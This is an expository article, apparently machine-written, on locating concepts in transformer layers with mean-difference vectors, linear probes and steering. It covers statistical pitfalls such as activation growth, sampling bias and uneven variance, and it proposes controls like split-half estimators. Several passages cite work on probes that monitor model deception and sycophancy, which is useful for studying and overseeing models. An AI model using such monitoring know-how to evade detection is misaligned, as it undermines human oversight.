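# Locating concepts in transformer layers with mean-difference vectors: pitfalls and controls

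## How concepts are located layer by layer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and revises them in a sequence of steps called layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Researchers often want to know at which layer a model handles a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a speaker is being deceptive. They usually run two sets of texts through the model, one with the concept and one without, and compare the activations at every layer. They then treat the layer where the two sets differ most, or where a simple classifier tells them apart best, as the place where the model represents or processes the concept.

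The difference between two average activations is easy to measure at each layer, but the difference can grow, and a classifier can improve, without the layer processing the concept. The difference can grow from one layer to the next because all activations grow. A classifier can improve because the noise around the difference shrinks, or because the model is about to output a different word after each kind of text. Inferring from these measurements that a layer processes the concept is therefore much less secure than it looks.

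### Inside a transformer

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position. This is the residual stream. Every layer has two blocks that change it. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can come to reflect a word at its beginning. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small ordinary neural network) works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there, so the stream at a given position after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

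x(ℓ) = embedding + outputs of both blocks in layer 1 + … + outputs of both blocks in layer ℓ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one block adds stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. The paper reports hints that some blocks do this. If a block in layer 6 adds a vector that separates true statements from false ones, a classifier at layer 20 can still find that vector, even if no layer in between changed it.

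Before each block, layer normalisation makes a rescaled copy of the stream, so the block's input stays roughly the same size however long the stream vector has become. The stream keeps its raw length, so a distance measured in the stream is not the distance the next block receives. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to draw the next token. The last layers therefore have to leave the stream in a state that favours the next token, whatever concept a researcher is studying.

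### The procedure

The first step is to write contrast texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, applied the whole procedure to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For deception, they took 306 true facts and made two versions of each, one after an instruction to be honest and one after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the model could still finish it honestly or deceptively, and measured only on the truncated fact, which is identical in both versions. Measuring on the instruction itself would have revealed the label through the words "honest" and "deceptive". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, instead used pairs of identical multiple-choice questions that differ only in the answer letter at the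 end.

A text has many token positions, but the comparison needs one vector or score per text, so researchers either take the last token or average over several. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats this as a separate design choice, alongside the choice of texts. Some studies scan positions as well as layers. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for example, uses a separate probe for each of nine token positions at every sampled layer. The best choice can depend on the concept. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the last token gave the best detectors of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) but the worst detectors of high-stakes situations. The sycophantic replies differed from the candid ones mainly in their closing word, whereas the evidence for high stakes was spread over the whole conversation.

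Next comes the subtraction. With μ⁺(ℓ) for the mean activation on texts with the concept at layer ℓ, and μ⁻(ℓ) for the mean on texts without it, the mean-difference vector is

v(ℓ) = μ⁺(ℓ) − μ⁻(ℓ)

When the texts come in pairs, taking the mean difference cancels whatever both members share but keeps any systematic difference, including ones nobody meant to study. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that their activations always fell into two clusters according to whether the text ended in "A" or "B", so they had to look for a further separation by behaviour. The separation by behaviour appeared rather abruptly, about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

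A score then summarizes each layer in one number. The simplest is the length of v(ℓ), either raw or relative to the spread within the classes. The other common score comes from a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts the concept when the sum passes a threshold. Probe accuracy is the share of new texts that the probe classifies correctly; with two equally common classes, guessing gets 50%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold. The mean-difference vector can itself serve as a probe that scores each text by projecting its activation onto the vector.

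Plotting the score against depth gives the layer curve, and its highest point is the peak layer. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio's curve stayed at an AUROC of 0.996 or more from layer 11 to layer 20 and reached 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest of the best layers. This is a reasonable way to pick a layer for a detector, but it is weak evidence of where deception is located in the network, since ten layers score within half a percentage point of one another. The same procedure gave layer 20 for high stakes (AUROC 0.949) and layer 19 for sycophancy (AUROC 0.940).

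### Where the method came from

Layerwise probes began with image models. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. They noted that a deeper layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layers before it, so the error rate measures how easily a linear classifier can use that information. The error can fall across layers even if the network has learned nothing. When they probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

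Mean-difference vectors became common in work on language models in 2023. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step method: design the texts, collect the activations, and fit a linear model. It mainly uses the direction along which paired differences vary most, and lists the difference between class means as one alternative. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs and used the result for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and measuring how the output changes.

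Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the best early case for the plain mean difference. They derived directions from true and false statements about cities, then added them to the activations on false statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference vector moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gives for true statements. The direction from a logistic-regression probe, the standard kind of linear probe, moved them only 13% of the way. The two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so similar accuracy as classifiers does not guarantee similar effects on the model.

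### What people use the peak for

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) calls the search for a single best layer the dominant approach in the field. Henry objects that this search finds the layer where a concept is most legible but doesn't explain how the concept got there.

Choosing the layer where a concept can be read best is least problematic for monitoring. A detector only has to read the concept, so that layer is the right one by definition, at least on texts like those in the training set. Bajwa and Poesio report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, placed its deception probe at layer 22 of an 80-layer model, and that another group chose layer 31 of 80 to detect high-stakes conversations.

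The layer where a concept is easiest to detect is only a guess at where steering will work best. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) list the current ways to pick a steering layer, which are probe accuracy, separability, activation differences, or simply taking the middle third of the network. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a typical case, takes its vector from layer 40, in the middle of the range where probe accuracy is high. Nguyen and colleagues steered several models towards six personality traits, and choosing the layer with the best class separation did not always help. Without steering, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model put 64.3% probability on the desired answers. Steering at the layer with the best separation lowered this to 61.1%, compared with 63.9% for a randomly chosen layer. On a Llama model of the same size, the same rule raised the probability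 from 66.7% to 72.8%. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective layers also differ widely between concepts.

Others try every layer instead of guessing. Panickssery and colleagues did this and chose layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a similar scan, followed by a finer search over nine neighbouring layers at nine steering strengths. Anyone who steers at a badly chosen layer will see that it works poorly. The third use, supporting a claim such as "the model processes sentiment at layer 15", has no such check, because the procedure would look the same if the claim were false.

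### Three meanings of "where"

Locating a concept is difficult partly because "where" has three meanings. A concept is readable at a layer if a probe can recover it from the activations there. A layer computes the concept if its blocks produce it from inputs that did not yet contain it in that form. A layer uses the concept if removing the concept from its input would change its output.

A model can compute a concept in one layer, separate it most clearly in a second and use it in a third, as this invented example illustrates. Suppose a 30-layer model receives restaurant reviews such as "The soup was not warm." and has to write "good" or "bad" a few tokens later. In layer 6, at the full stop, the attention block collects "not" and "warm", and the MLP block combines them and adds a vector for an unfavourable review. Favourable reviews get the opposite vector. The two class means are now 2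 units apart, and no later block changes that distance. But reviews also differ in dish, price and length, which scatters them along the same direction with a standard deviation of 2. If the scatter is bell-shaped and the classes are equally common, a cut halfway between the means classifies 69% of reviews correctly. By layer 15, other blocks have cancelled most of the information about dishes, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 and raises accuracy to 89%. By layer 23, new information has raised the standard deviation to 1.25 and lowered accuracy to 79%. In layer 24, an attention block at the answer position copies the vector from the full stop, and the model writes "bad".

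In this model, layer 6 computed the verdict and layer 24 used it. A probe survey would instead locate the verdict at layer 15, because the noise decreased up to that layer.

To find where a model computes a concept and where it uses it, researchers have to intervene on the model. Ablation means removing a direction or a component from the activations and measuring what changes. Activation patching means replacing activations in one run with those from another and measuring the change in output. In the restaurant model, researchers can patch the vector at the full stop of an unfavourable review into the run on a favourable one. Patching after layer 5 or earlier has no effect, because layer 6 has not yet copied information from the review's words to the full stop. Patching after any layer from 6 to 23 flips the answer. Patching after layer 24 or later has no effect, because the model has already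 copied the information to the answer position. The effect thus starts where the model computes the concept and stops where the model uses it, and its size is constant in between, with no peak at layer 15.

Marks and Tegmark ran this kind of test on a real model. They took two prompts that differed only in whether the last statement placed Chicago or Toronto in Canada, swapped activations one position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the final position, where the upcoming answer could already be read. They inferred that the middle group encodes whether the statement is true. This is plausible, but the swap alone does not establish it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*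 (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an intervention can prove a component relevant without showing what it computes, just as a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

The difference between information that can be read from a layer and information the model uses is easiest to see in a small model with a known task. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained 10-layer transformers to output the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, and linear probes recovered that quotient almost perfectly (R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect) from the residual stream at the token for D. However, the answer positions took only D from that token. Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing everything those positions fetch from the token with values from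 another problem. No answers changed when the other problem had a different N or a different B, but 99.8% switched to the other problem's answer when it had a different D.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a similar gap in an 80-layer Llama model that had to infer from a conversation how expert its partner was. Probe accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 (chance was 0.25) and was near chance by layer 40. Adding the difference between the activations for an expert and a novice partner at layer 8 had almost no effect on a readout at the last layer (0.01, where 1 is full transfer), while adding it at layer 36 had an effect of 0.86. Some of that rise is built into the design, because a vector added late passes through fewer blocks that could overwrite it before the readout. The near-zero result at layer 8 is more informative, though it comes from one model and 28 synthetic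 dialogues.

Choosing layers by probe accuracy can also miss the ones that affect the prediction. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang study image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions showing the objects flipped the prediction, though probes found little there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

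The three behaviours that Bajwa and Poesio tested fall in between. Deception was easiest to read at layer 12, within the range where it was easiest to steer (layers 11 to 15). High stakes was easiest to read at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but both were easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10. These steering layers also depend on which output is measured. Bajwa and Poesio selected them by the model's yes-or-no judgements of a transcript. On unfamiliar test sets for deception and high stakes, steering at those layers shifted the judgements but barely changed the text the model wrote.

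## What the mathematics predicts when the concept does not change

In the restaurant model, a probe did best at layer 15 only because the noise around a fixed difference was lowest there. Other changes can also alter the shape of a layer curve, and elementary statistics predicts by how much. A peak is evidence about a concept only to the extent that growth, sampling noise and uneven variance cannot explain it.

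It helps to picture the activations of one class at one layer as a cloud of points, one point per text. The centre of the cloud is the class mean μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes its shape: how much each dimension varies, and how far pairs of dimensions vary together. The variances add up to the trace, tr(Σ), which is also the average squared distance between a text's activation and the centre. With Σ₊ and Σ₋ for the two classes, Σ̄ for their average and ‖v‖ for the length of the mean-difference vector, two common scores are

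normalised separation: S = ‖v‖ / √tr(Σ̄)

d-prime: d′ = ‖v‖ / σᵥ

where σᵥ is the within-class standard deviation along v alone. S counts the spread in every direction, whereas d′ counts only the spread along the line that joins the two means. Henry tracks concepts with S, and the signal-to-noise ratio in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) is the same quantity squared and halved. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used d′ to predict which behaviours respond to steering, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) adopts the same score. If both clouds are bell-shaped and equally wide along v, a cut halfway between the means classifies 69% of texts correctly at d′ = 1, 84% at 2 and 98% at 4.

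### When all activations grow

Suppose that each layer multiplies every activation by the same factor g and does nothing else. Both class means grow by g, so their difference does too, while variances grow by g²:

v(ℓ+1) = g·μ₊(ℓ) − g·μ₋(ℓ) = g·v(ℓ)

Σ(ℓ+1) = g²·Σ(ℓ)

The spread is the square root of a variance, so it grows by a factor of g, which cancels in both S and d′. A probe's accuracy also stays the same, since a threshold g times higher gives the same classifications. Only the raw length of v changes. At g = 1.045, roughly the growth rate of GPT-2 XL, v becomes 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 times longer over 48 layers. A plot of raw length would then peak at the last layer for every concept, including one that the model had finished computing by layer 3.

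The late layers do write the concept in this case. Blocks can only add to the stream, so a layer that multiplies it by 1.045 has to add 4.5% of everything already there, including 4.5% of v. But after layer normalisation, the next block receives exactly the input it would have received without any growth.

The stream does not always grow uniformly. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy calculation that treats the layers' outputs as independent random vectors of length 1. Their squared lengths add up, so the stream is about √L long after L layers. If these additions vary from text to text but have nothing to do with the concept, v keeps its length while the clouds widen. Between layers 12 and 48, the spread doubles and S halves, although no layer has removed any of the concept. So the raw length of v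 can rise, and the normalised separation can fall, without v changing direction.

Scale can differ far more between models than between layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, compared posts about self-harm with other posts in four models and two datasets. The raw separation was 3.1 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset and 6,767, about 2,000 times larger, for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on the other. Yet the two models had similar separability at their best layers for probing, with a d′ of 1.26 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

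In theory, growth in activation length does not affect probe accuracy, but in practice it can, because most researchers train probes with a penalty on large weights. If activations are g times longer, weights g times smaller produce the same scores, and the penalty on them is g² times smaller. After growth by a factor of 8.3, the same penalty setting is effectively 68 times weaker. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used one penalty setting at all layers and did not rescale the activations, so this could explain some of the late rise in their probe curves. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical length before training removes the problem.

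Another remedy is to measure the layer-normalised copies of the activations that the blocks receive. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) tests whether this matters for structural probes, which reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from its activations. The probes recovered at most 77.55% of the tree's links from raw activations, at the 16th measuring point, and at most 77.41% from normalised activations, at the 15th. The difference averaged half a percentage point and exceeded 1.5 points only at the deepest layers, where the raw activations grew sharply. A small difference is expected because a trained probe, unlike the raw length of v, can absorb every step of layer normalisation except the division by each token's own spread.

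### When the difference is only sampling noise

Researchers never have the true class means. They have averages over n₊ texts with the concept and n₋ without it, and each average misses the true mean by a random error, ε₊ or ε₋. The estimated vector is v̂ = v + ε₊ − ε₋, and its squared length is

‖v̂‖² = ‖v‖² + 2v·(ε₊ − ε₋) + ‖ε₊ − ε₋‖²

The middle term averages to zero, because the errors point along v as often as against it. The last term is a square and can't be negative, so it always lengthens the estimate on average. Averaging n texts divides every variance by n, and so for independent texts

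E‖v̂‖² = ‖v‖² + tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

where E stands for the average over repeated samples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the special case in which the concept texts are fixed and only the N comparison texts are random. The variance of the vector is then tr(Σ)/N.

If activations have 4,000 dimensions with a variance of 2.5 in each, the trace of their covariance matrix is 10,000. With 100 texts per class and no true difference between the classes, the expected squared length of the mean-difference vector is 10,000/100 + 10,000/100 = 200, so the vector is about 14 units long. Using four times as many texts would only halve that length. The noise also grows with the activations, so if they grow by 4.5% per layer, the vector's length rises from 14 to 117 over 48 layers.

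The rising curve will probably also look smooth, because the estimate uses the same texts at every layer and the residual stream carries their accidental differences forward. If the concept texts happen to mention more animals, that difference will affect the estimates at both layer 10 and layer 11. A curve's smoothness is therefore not evidence that it reflects something real.

Noise affects the direction of v̂ as well as its length. In thousands of dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to any given direction. If the true difference in this example were also 14 units long, the estimate would therefore be about 20 units long and roughly 45 degrees from the true vector.

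Contrast pairs reduce the problem because they cancel the variation that both texts in a pair share. The noise term becomes tr(Σ_Δ)/n, where Σ_Δ is the covariance of the n paired differences. This term can be far smaller than the sum for unpaired texts, but it is never negative.

Dividing by the spread changes the bias but does not remove it. For unpaired classes of equal size n, the squared noise divided by tr(Σ̄) is 2/n, so S has a floor of about √(2/n), or 0.14 with 100 texts per class. Because this floor is the same at every layer and in every model, S is much easier to compare across layers than raw length.

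For d′, the bias can be enormous if researchers compute it on the texts that defined v̂. The estimated direction follows the accidental differences between those particular texts, so the texts look well separated along it. With equal variance in all d dimensions and no true difference, ‖v̂‖ is about σ√(2d/n) while the standard deviation along v̂ is σ. Hence

d′ ≈ √(2d/n)

With 4,000 dimensions and 100 texts per class, the spurious d′ is 8.9, so two classes that do not differ seem perfectly separated. The value is smaller for real activations because a few directions hold much of the variance. The d in the formula is then the effective number of dimensions, tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which equals the full number when the variance is even and approaches 1 when one direction holds nearly all of it. With 50 effective dimensions, the spurious d′ is about 1. The spurious d′ will therefore change from layer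 to layer if the variance becomes more or less concentrated.

Braun and *Sweep Less, Steer More* both compute d′ on the training activations. Braun compared behaviours within one model, normally with 250 pairs each, so the bias probably affects the ranking of behaviours less than the d′ values themselves. For a layer curve, it is safer to estimate the direction on some texts and measure d′ on others. The measured difference should also keep its sign, because taking the absolute value, as the usual formula for d′ does, makes the average positive again even when the two classes do not differ.

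### Removing the bias with independent halves

Measuring the squared length from two independent estimates also removes the bias. Split the texts at random into halves A and B, compute the mean-difference vector in each, and take the inner product of the two vectors instead of the square of one:

v̂_A · v̂_B = (v + ε_A)·(v + ε_B) = ‖v‖² + v·ε_B + ε_A·v + ε_A·ε_B

Now every noise term averages to zero, including the last, because the errors in the two halves are independent. If the classes do not differ, the result falls below zero about as often as above it. A true squared length cannot be negative, but replacing the negative values with zero would bring the bias back.

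In the example with 4,000 dimensions and no true difference, the ordinary squared length averages 200, while the split-half estimate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 6.3. A true difference 5 units long would raise the ordinary length from 14.1 to 15.0, an increase that would be hard to notice without knowing the baseline. The same difference would raise the split-half average from 0 to 25, about four standard deviations. The split-half estimate is less precise when variance is uneven across dimensions. With the same trace but only 50 effective dimensions, its standard deviation is 57.

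Neuroscientists have used this estimator for years, because they face the same problem when they compare brain regions with different amounts of measurement noise. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, derived its mean and variance for functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue. They first rescale the measurements so the noise is roughly equal and uncorrelated across cubes, then take inner products between independent scanning runs. In a simulation with no true differences, their test for a distance above zero gave false alarms 4.97% of the time at a nominal 5%. In one person's left motor cortex, the test distinguished all ten pairs of fingers on the right hand and six of the ten on the left. An ordinary distance would have been positive for every pair, whether or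 not activity in that region differed between the fingers.

Removing the bias adds some variance. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) gives the factor of increase as M/(M−1) for M independent parts of the data. The variance doubles with two halves but grows by only 11% with ten parts, each compared with the average of the rest.

Statisticians reached nearly the same solution while working on genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. In *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, Chen and Qin (2010) write the squared difference between two averages as a sum of inner products between individual samples. They leave out the products of a sample with itself, which cause all of the bias. An earlier method by Bai and Saranadasa kept these products and subtracted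 an estimate of the trace term. Because Chen and Qin's statistic uses all pairs of different samples, its standard deviation in the running example is 4.5 instead of 6.3.

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that the split-half estimate equals the average squared distance between conditions minus the average squared distance within conditions, with every distance taken across the two halves. They then add the between-condition distances inside each half, which lowers the variance further. On recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, this version was slightly more consistent across sessions than the split-half estimate. They also recommend a version that averages over all pairs of trials. For squared distances, this is algebraically identical to Chen and Qin's statistic.

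These refinements require care with contrast pairs. Caplette and Lippé assume that the noise in one condition is unrelated to the noise in the other, even within the same half. Two texts that share a prompt violate this assumption. They lie closer together than unrelated texts, so including the distance between them biases the result downwards. The plain split-half estimator is safer for paired texts, provided both members of each pair are in the same half. Texts written from one template should also stay in the same half, because otherwise the errors in the two halves will be related.

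Splitting the data removes only the effect of random sampling. The true difference still grows by a factor of g per layer, so its square grows by g² and must be divided by some measure of spread. If all the deceptive texts contain a word that the honest ones lack, both halves contain that difference, so the inner product keeps it.

### When variance is uneven

Anisotropy means that activations fill space unevenly. All texts may share a large offset, or a few directions may hold most of the variance, and these two forms have different consequences.

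A shared offset cancels in a difference of means, since (c + μ₊) − (c + μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋ for any vector c, but not in a cosine, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way. If the class means differ by 10 units, perpendicular to an offset 100 units long, the cosine between them is 0.995, so the classes look almost identical. If the offset is only 10 units long at another layer, the cosine is 0.6, although the difference between the classes is the same. Dividing ‖v‖ by the length of the residual stream has the same weakness, giving 0.10 at the layer with the larger offset and 0.89 at the other.

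*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports such offsets in a few coordinates with huge values, which can dominate the length of the stream but contribute little variance because they stay roughly constant across inputs. They would strongly affect a ratio to the stream's length but hardly affect S.

Uneven variance, by contrast, does not cancel when the means are subtracted. For example, two layers with two dimensions each can have the same mean-difference vector, (1, 0), but different variances within each class. At the first layer, the variance is 0.01 along the first dimension and 1.99 along the second. At the second layer, it is 1 along each. The trace of the within-class covariance matrix is 2 at both layers, so normalised separation is also the same, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. But d′ is 1/0.1 = 10 at the first layer and 1/1 = 1 at the second. A threshold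 halfway between the class means therefore makes almost no errors at the first layer but misclassifies 31% of texts at the second.

The two scores differ so much because they are linked by the share of the variance that lies along v:

(S/d′)² = σᵥ² / tr(Σ̄)

That share is 0.5% at the first layer and 50% at the second. S can also change while the separation along v stays the same. If the variance along the second dimension rises from 1 to 199, S falls tenfold and d′ remains at 1. Henry acknowledges that a few dimensions dominate the trace in real residual streams and that layers with equal S can differ in how separable the classes are. Henry chose S because it needs no training and is numerically stable. Those are good reasons, but they don't show whether a peak in S comes from v or from a few dimensions unrelated to the concept.

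d′ has a blind spot of its own. It looks only along v, and another direction may separate the classes better. Suppose that the mean difference is again (1, 0) and both variances are 1, but the two dimensions now have a correlation of 0.98. The second dimension has the same mean in both classes, so it carries no information about the concept by itself. It does closely track the noise in the first dimension, and a probe can subtract it to cancel most of that noise. Along v, d′ is still 1 and a halfway cut classifies 69% of texts correctly. Along the best direction d′ is 5, which gives 99%.

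That best value is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √(vᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ v)

The greatest separation along any direction, measured in within-class standard deviations, is the length of the mean-difference vector v after whitening, a linear transformation that makes the within-class variance 1 in every direction. Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction that achieves this separation, Σ̄⁻¹v, where Σ̄ is the within-class covariance. This direction is the same as that of v when the within-class variance is equal in all directions. Braun's thesis illustrates the difference with two clouds of points that overlap along the line between their means but that a tilted line separates fairly well.

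In this example, a probe can also improve without any change in the concept. If an attention block copies a record of the noise, such as the review's length, into the stream, a probe can use it immediately, even though v and the spread along v stay the same.

### What each measure withstands

The table compares the scores assuming the means and covariances are known exactly, then lists how each score fails in practice.

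| Measure | Definition | Unaffected by | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw length | ‖v‖ | Shared offset | Grows with the activations; is positive even without a true difference; ignores spread |
| Length over residual norm | ‖v‖ divided by the average length of the activations | Uniform growth | Falls when a shared offset grows; keeps the noise bias; ignores spread |
| Normalised separation | ‖v‖ / √tr(Σ̄) | Uniform growth, shared offset | Changes with variance unrelated to the concept; has a noise floor of about √(2/n) |
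| d-prime along v | ‖v‖ / σᵥ | Uniform growth, shared offset, variance perpendicular to v | Misses better directions; is far too high on the texts that defined v |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(vᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ v) | Any invertible linear transformation, shared offset | Needs an inverse covariance, which small samples do not provide; has a large noise bias |
| Probe accuracy | Share of new texts classified correctly | Any invertible linear transformation and shared offset, if the probe has no weight penalty | Saturates at 100%; depends on the penalty and on the number of training texts |

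In theory, the Mahalanobis distance is the best measure of how well a linear probe could read a concept, but it is the hardest to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 texts per class, the estimated covariance matrix has non-zero variance in at most 198 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,898, so the matrix has no inverse. Any slight difference between the means in those directions would count as infinitely significant. Having more texts than dimensions would not fully solve the problem. Chen and Qin point out that when the two numbers are similar, the largest and smallest estimated variances do not converge to the true ones, and the classical test based on the inverse loses power.

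The common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix. Diedrichsen and colleagues keep the estimated variances and reduce the covariances between dimensions by a fraction h, and about 0.4 worked well for their brain scans. Shrinkage makes the inverse stable but discards some of the correlation a probe could use. In the example with a correlation of 0.98, h = 0.4 lowers the computed distance from 5.0 to 1.2. If the amount of shrinkage differs between layers, some of the curve's variation will come from that difference.

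Noise is also a bigger problem after whitening, because every dimension then counts equally. Even with the exact covariance, 4,000 dimensions and 100 texts per class produce an average squared distance of 80 (a distance of about 9) between the means of two classes that don't differ. Taking the dot product of whitened difference vectors from independent halves of the texts removes this bias. If the covariance is estimated from separate texts, errors in the estimate can distort the size of a real difference but can't create one on average.

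Probe accuracy avoids the explicit inverse, but it saturates. A d′ of 6 gives 99.9% accuracy and a d′ of 12 gives 100%, and a test on 200 texts will rarely distinguish them. The plateau in Bajwa and Poesio's deception curve could therefore hide a doubling of separation somewhere in those ten layers. If the classes are normally distributed, the reported AUROC of 0.996 corresponds to a d′ of about 3.7, while 1.000 after rounding fits any d′ above 4.6. For this reason, *Decoding and geometry of ten finger movements in human posterior parietal cortex* treats the Mahalanobis distance as a version of classification accuracy that does not saturate. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, also reported a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance alongside classifier results when they tested whether the brain's map of the fingers survived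 amputation.

Below the ceiling, random error can make one layer look better than the others. At a true accuracy of 90%, a test on 200 texts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If 48 layers were all equally accurate and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the average by nearly 5 points through chance alone. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces the gap, but measured accuracy will still peak somewhere even if true accuracy is the same at every layer.

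The choice of measure can shift a real peak by many layers. In a 28-layer Llama model, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found the highest d′ for self-harm at layer 14 (2.20), while the probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27 (0.972). In the Gemma model, d′ was only 1.18 at the best probe layer, which would give an AUROC of about 0.80 for normally distributed classes, but the probe reached 0.969. They conclude that Gemma's signal is spread across many dimensions instead of lying in one direction, but spread alone cannot explain the gap, because a mean-difference vector adds up contributions from any number of dimensions. If the variance were even and uncorrelated, the vector would separate the classes as well as any probe. More likely, the variance is uneven or correlated, so the probe can avoid or cancel noise that lies along v. That would also explain why the Llama probe kept improving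 for 13 layers after d′ peaked.

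## Measured growth and unevenness of activations across layers

How much activation growth and uneven variance distort a layer curve depends on the model. The norm of one model's residual stream may grow by half across the middle layers while another's quadruples. In some layers, a single dimension out of several hundred determines which activations appear similar.

### How fast activations grow

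Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The residual stream vectors grew longer with depth in all seven models, most steeply in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Their lengths also varied widely from token to token. Layer normalisation gave every vector a length of about 64 in models with 4,096 dimensions, and it reduced the standard deviation of the lengths by a factor of 10 to 100.

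Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that activation vectors grew in length by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers they analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports factors of 3.1 for GPT-J, 3.7 for Pythia and 8.8 for Llama over five layers, which exclude the last part of each network. At each of those layers, the vectors in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer than those in Llama. The two papers cover different ranges of layers, so their totals can't be used to rank the models, but no single correction could fit all six.

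Assuming a fixed percentage of growth per layer may not work, even within one model. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream grows at a nearly constant rate of about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in all. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Dhor and Chen measured growth of 32.6% per layer. At that rate the stream would become about 26,000 times longer over 36 layers, so the figure can describe only part of the network. Dividing by each layer's own spread avoids assuming any rate.

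Designers can also remove the growth or add to it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the running sum by the square root of the number of blocks that have contributed to it, which keeps the stream's length roughly level. This would distort a raw curve in the opposite direction. If the tenth block writes a difference between two classes and no later block changes it, the division shrinks that difference to a third of its size by the ninetieth block. The raw curve would peak at the tenth block and then decline, although no block had removed the difference. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead treats growth as a useful marker of depth. Its learned settings raise the variance of the stream in a 1.3-billion-parameter model to between 4 and 100 times the original.

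### Why a fixed-size update matters less later

A vector of a given length has more effect on a short stream than on a long one. Adding 10 units at a right angle turns a stream 100 units long by 5.7 degrees, but turns one 440 units long by only 1.3 degrees. The next block receives a copy rescaled to a standard length, so the addition to the longer stream reaches that block about 4.4 times weaker.

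The same goes for the mean-difference vector v: if its raw length stays constant, it becomes a weaker input with every layer of growth.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain why later blocks should lose influence. When training starts, every block's output has the same expected length, but the sum it is added to gets longer with each layer. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages this by penalizing large weights.

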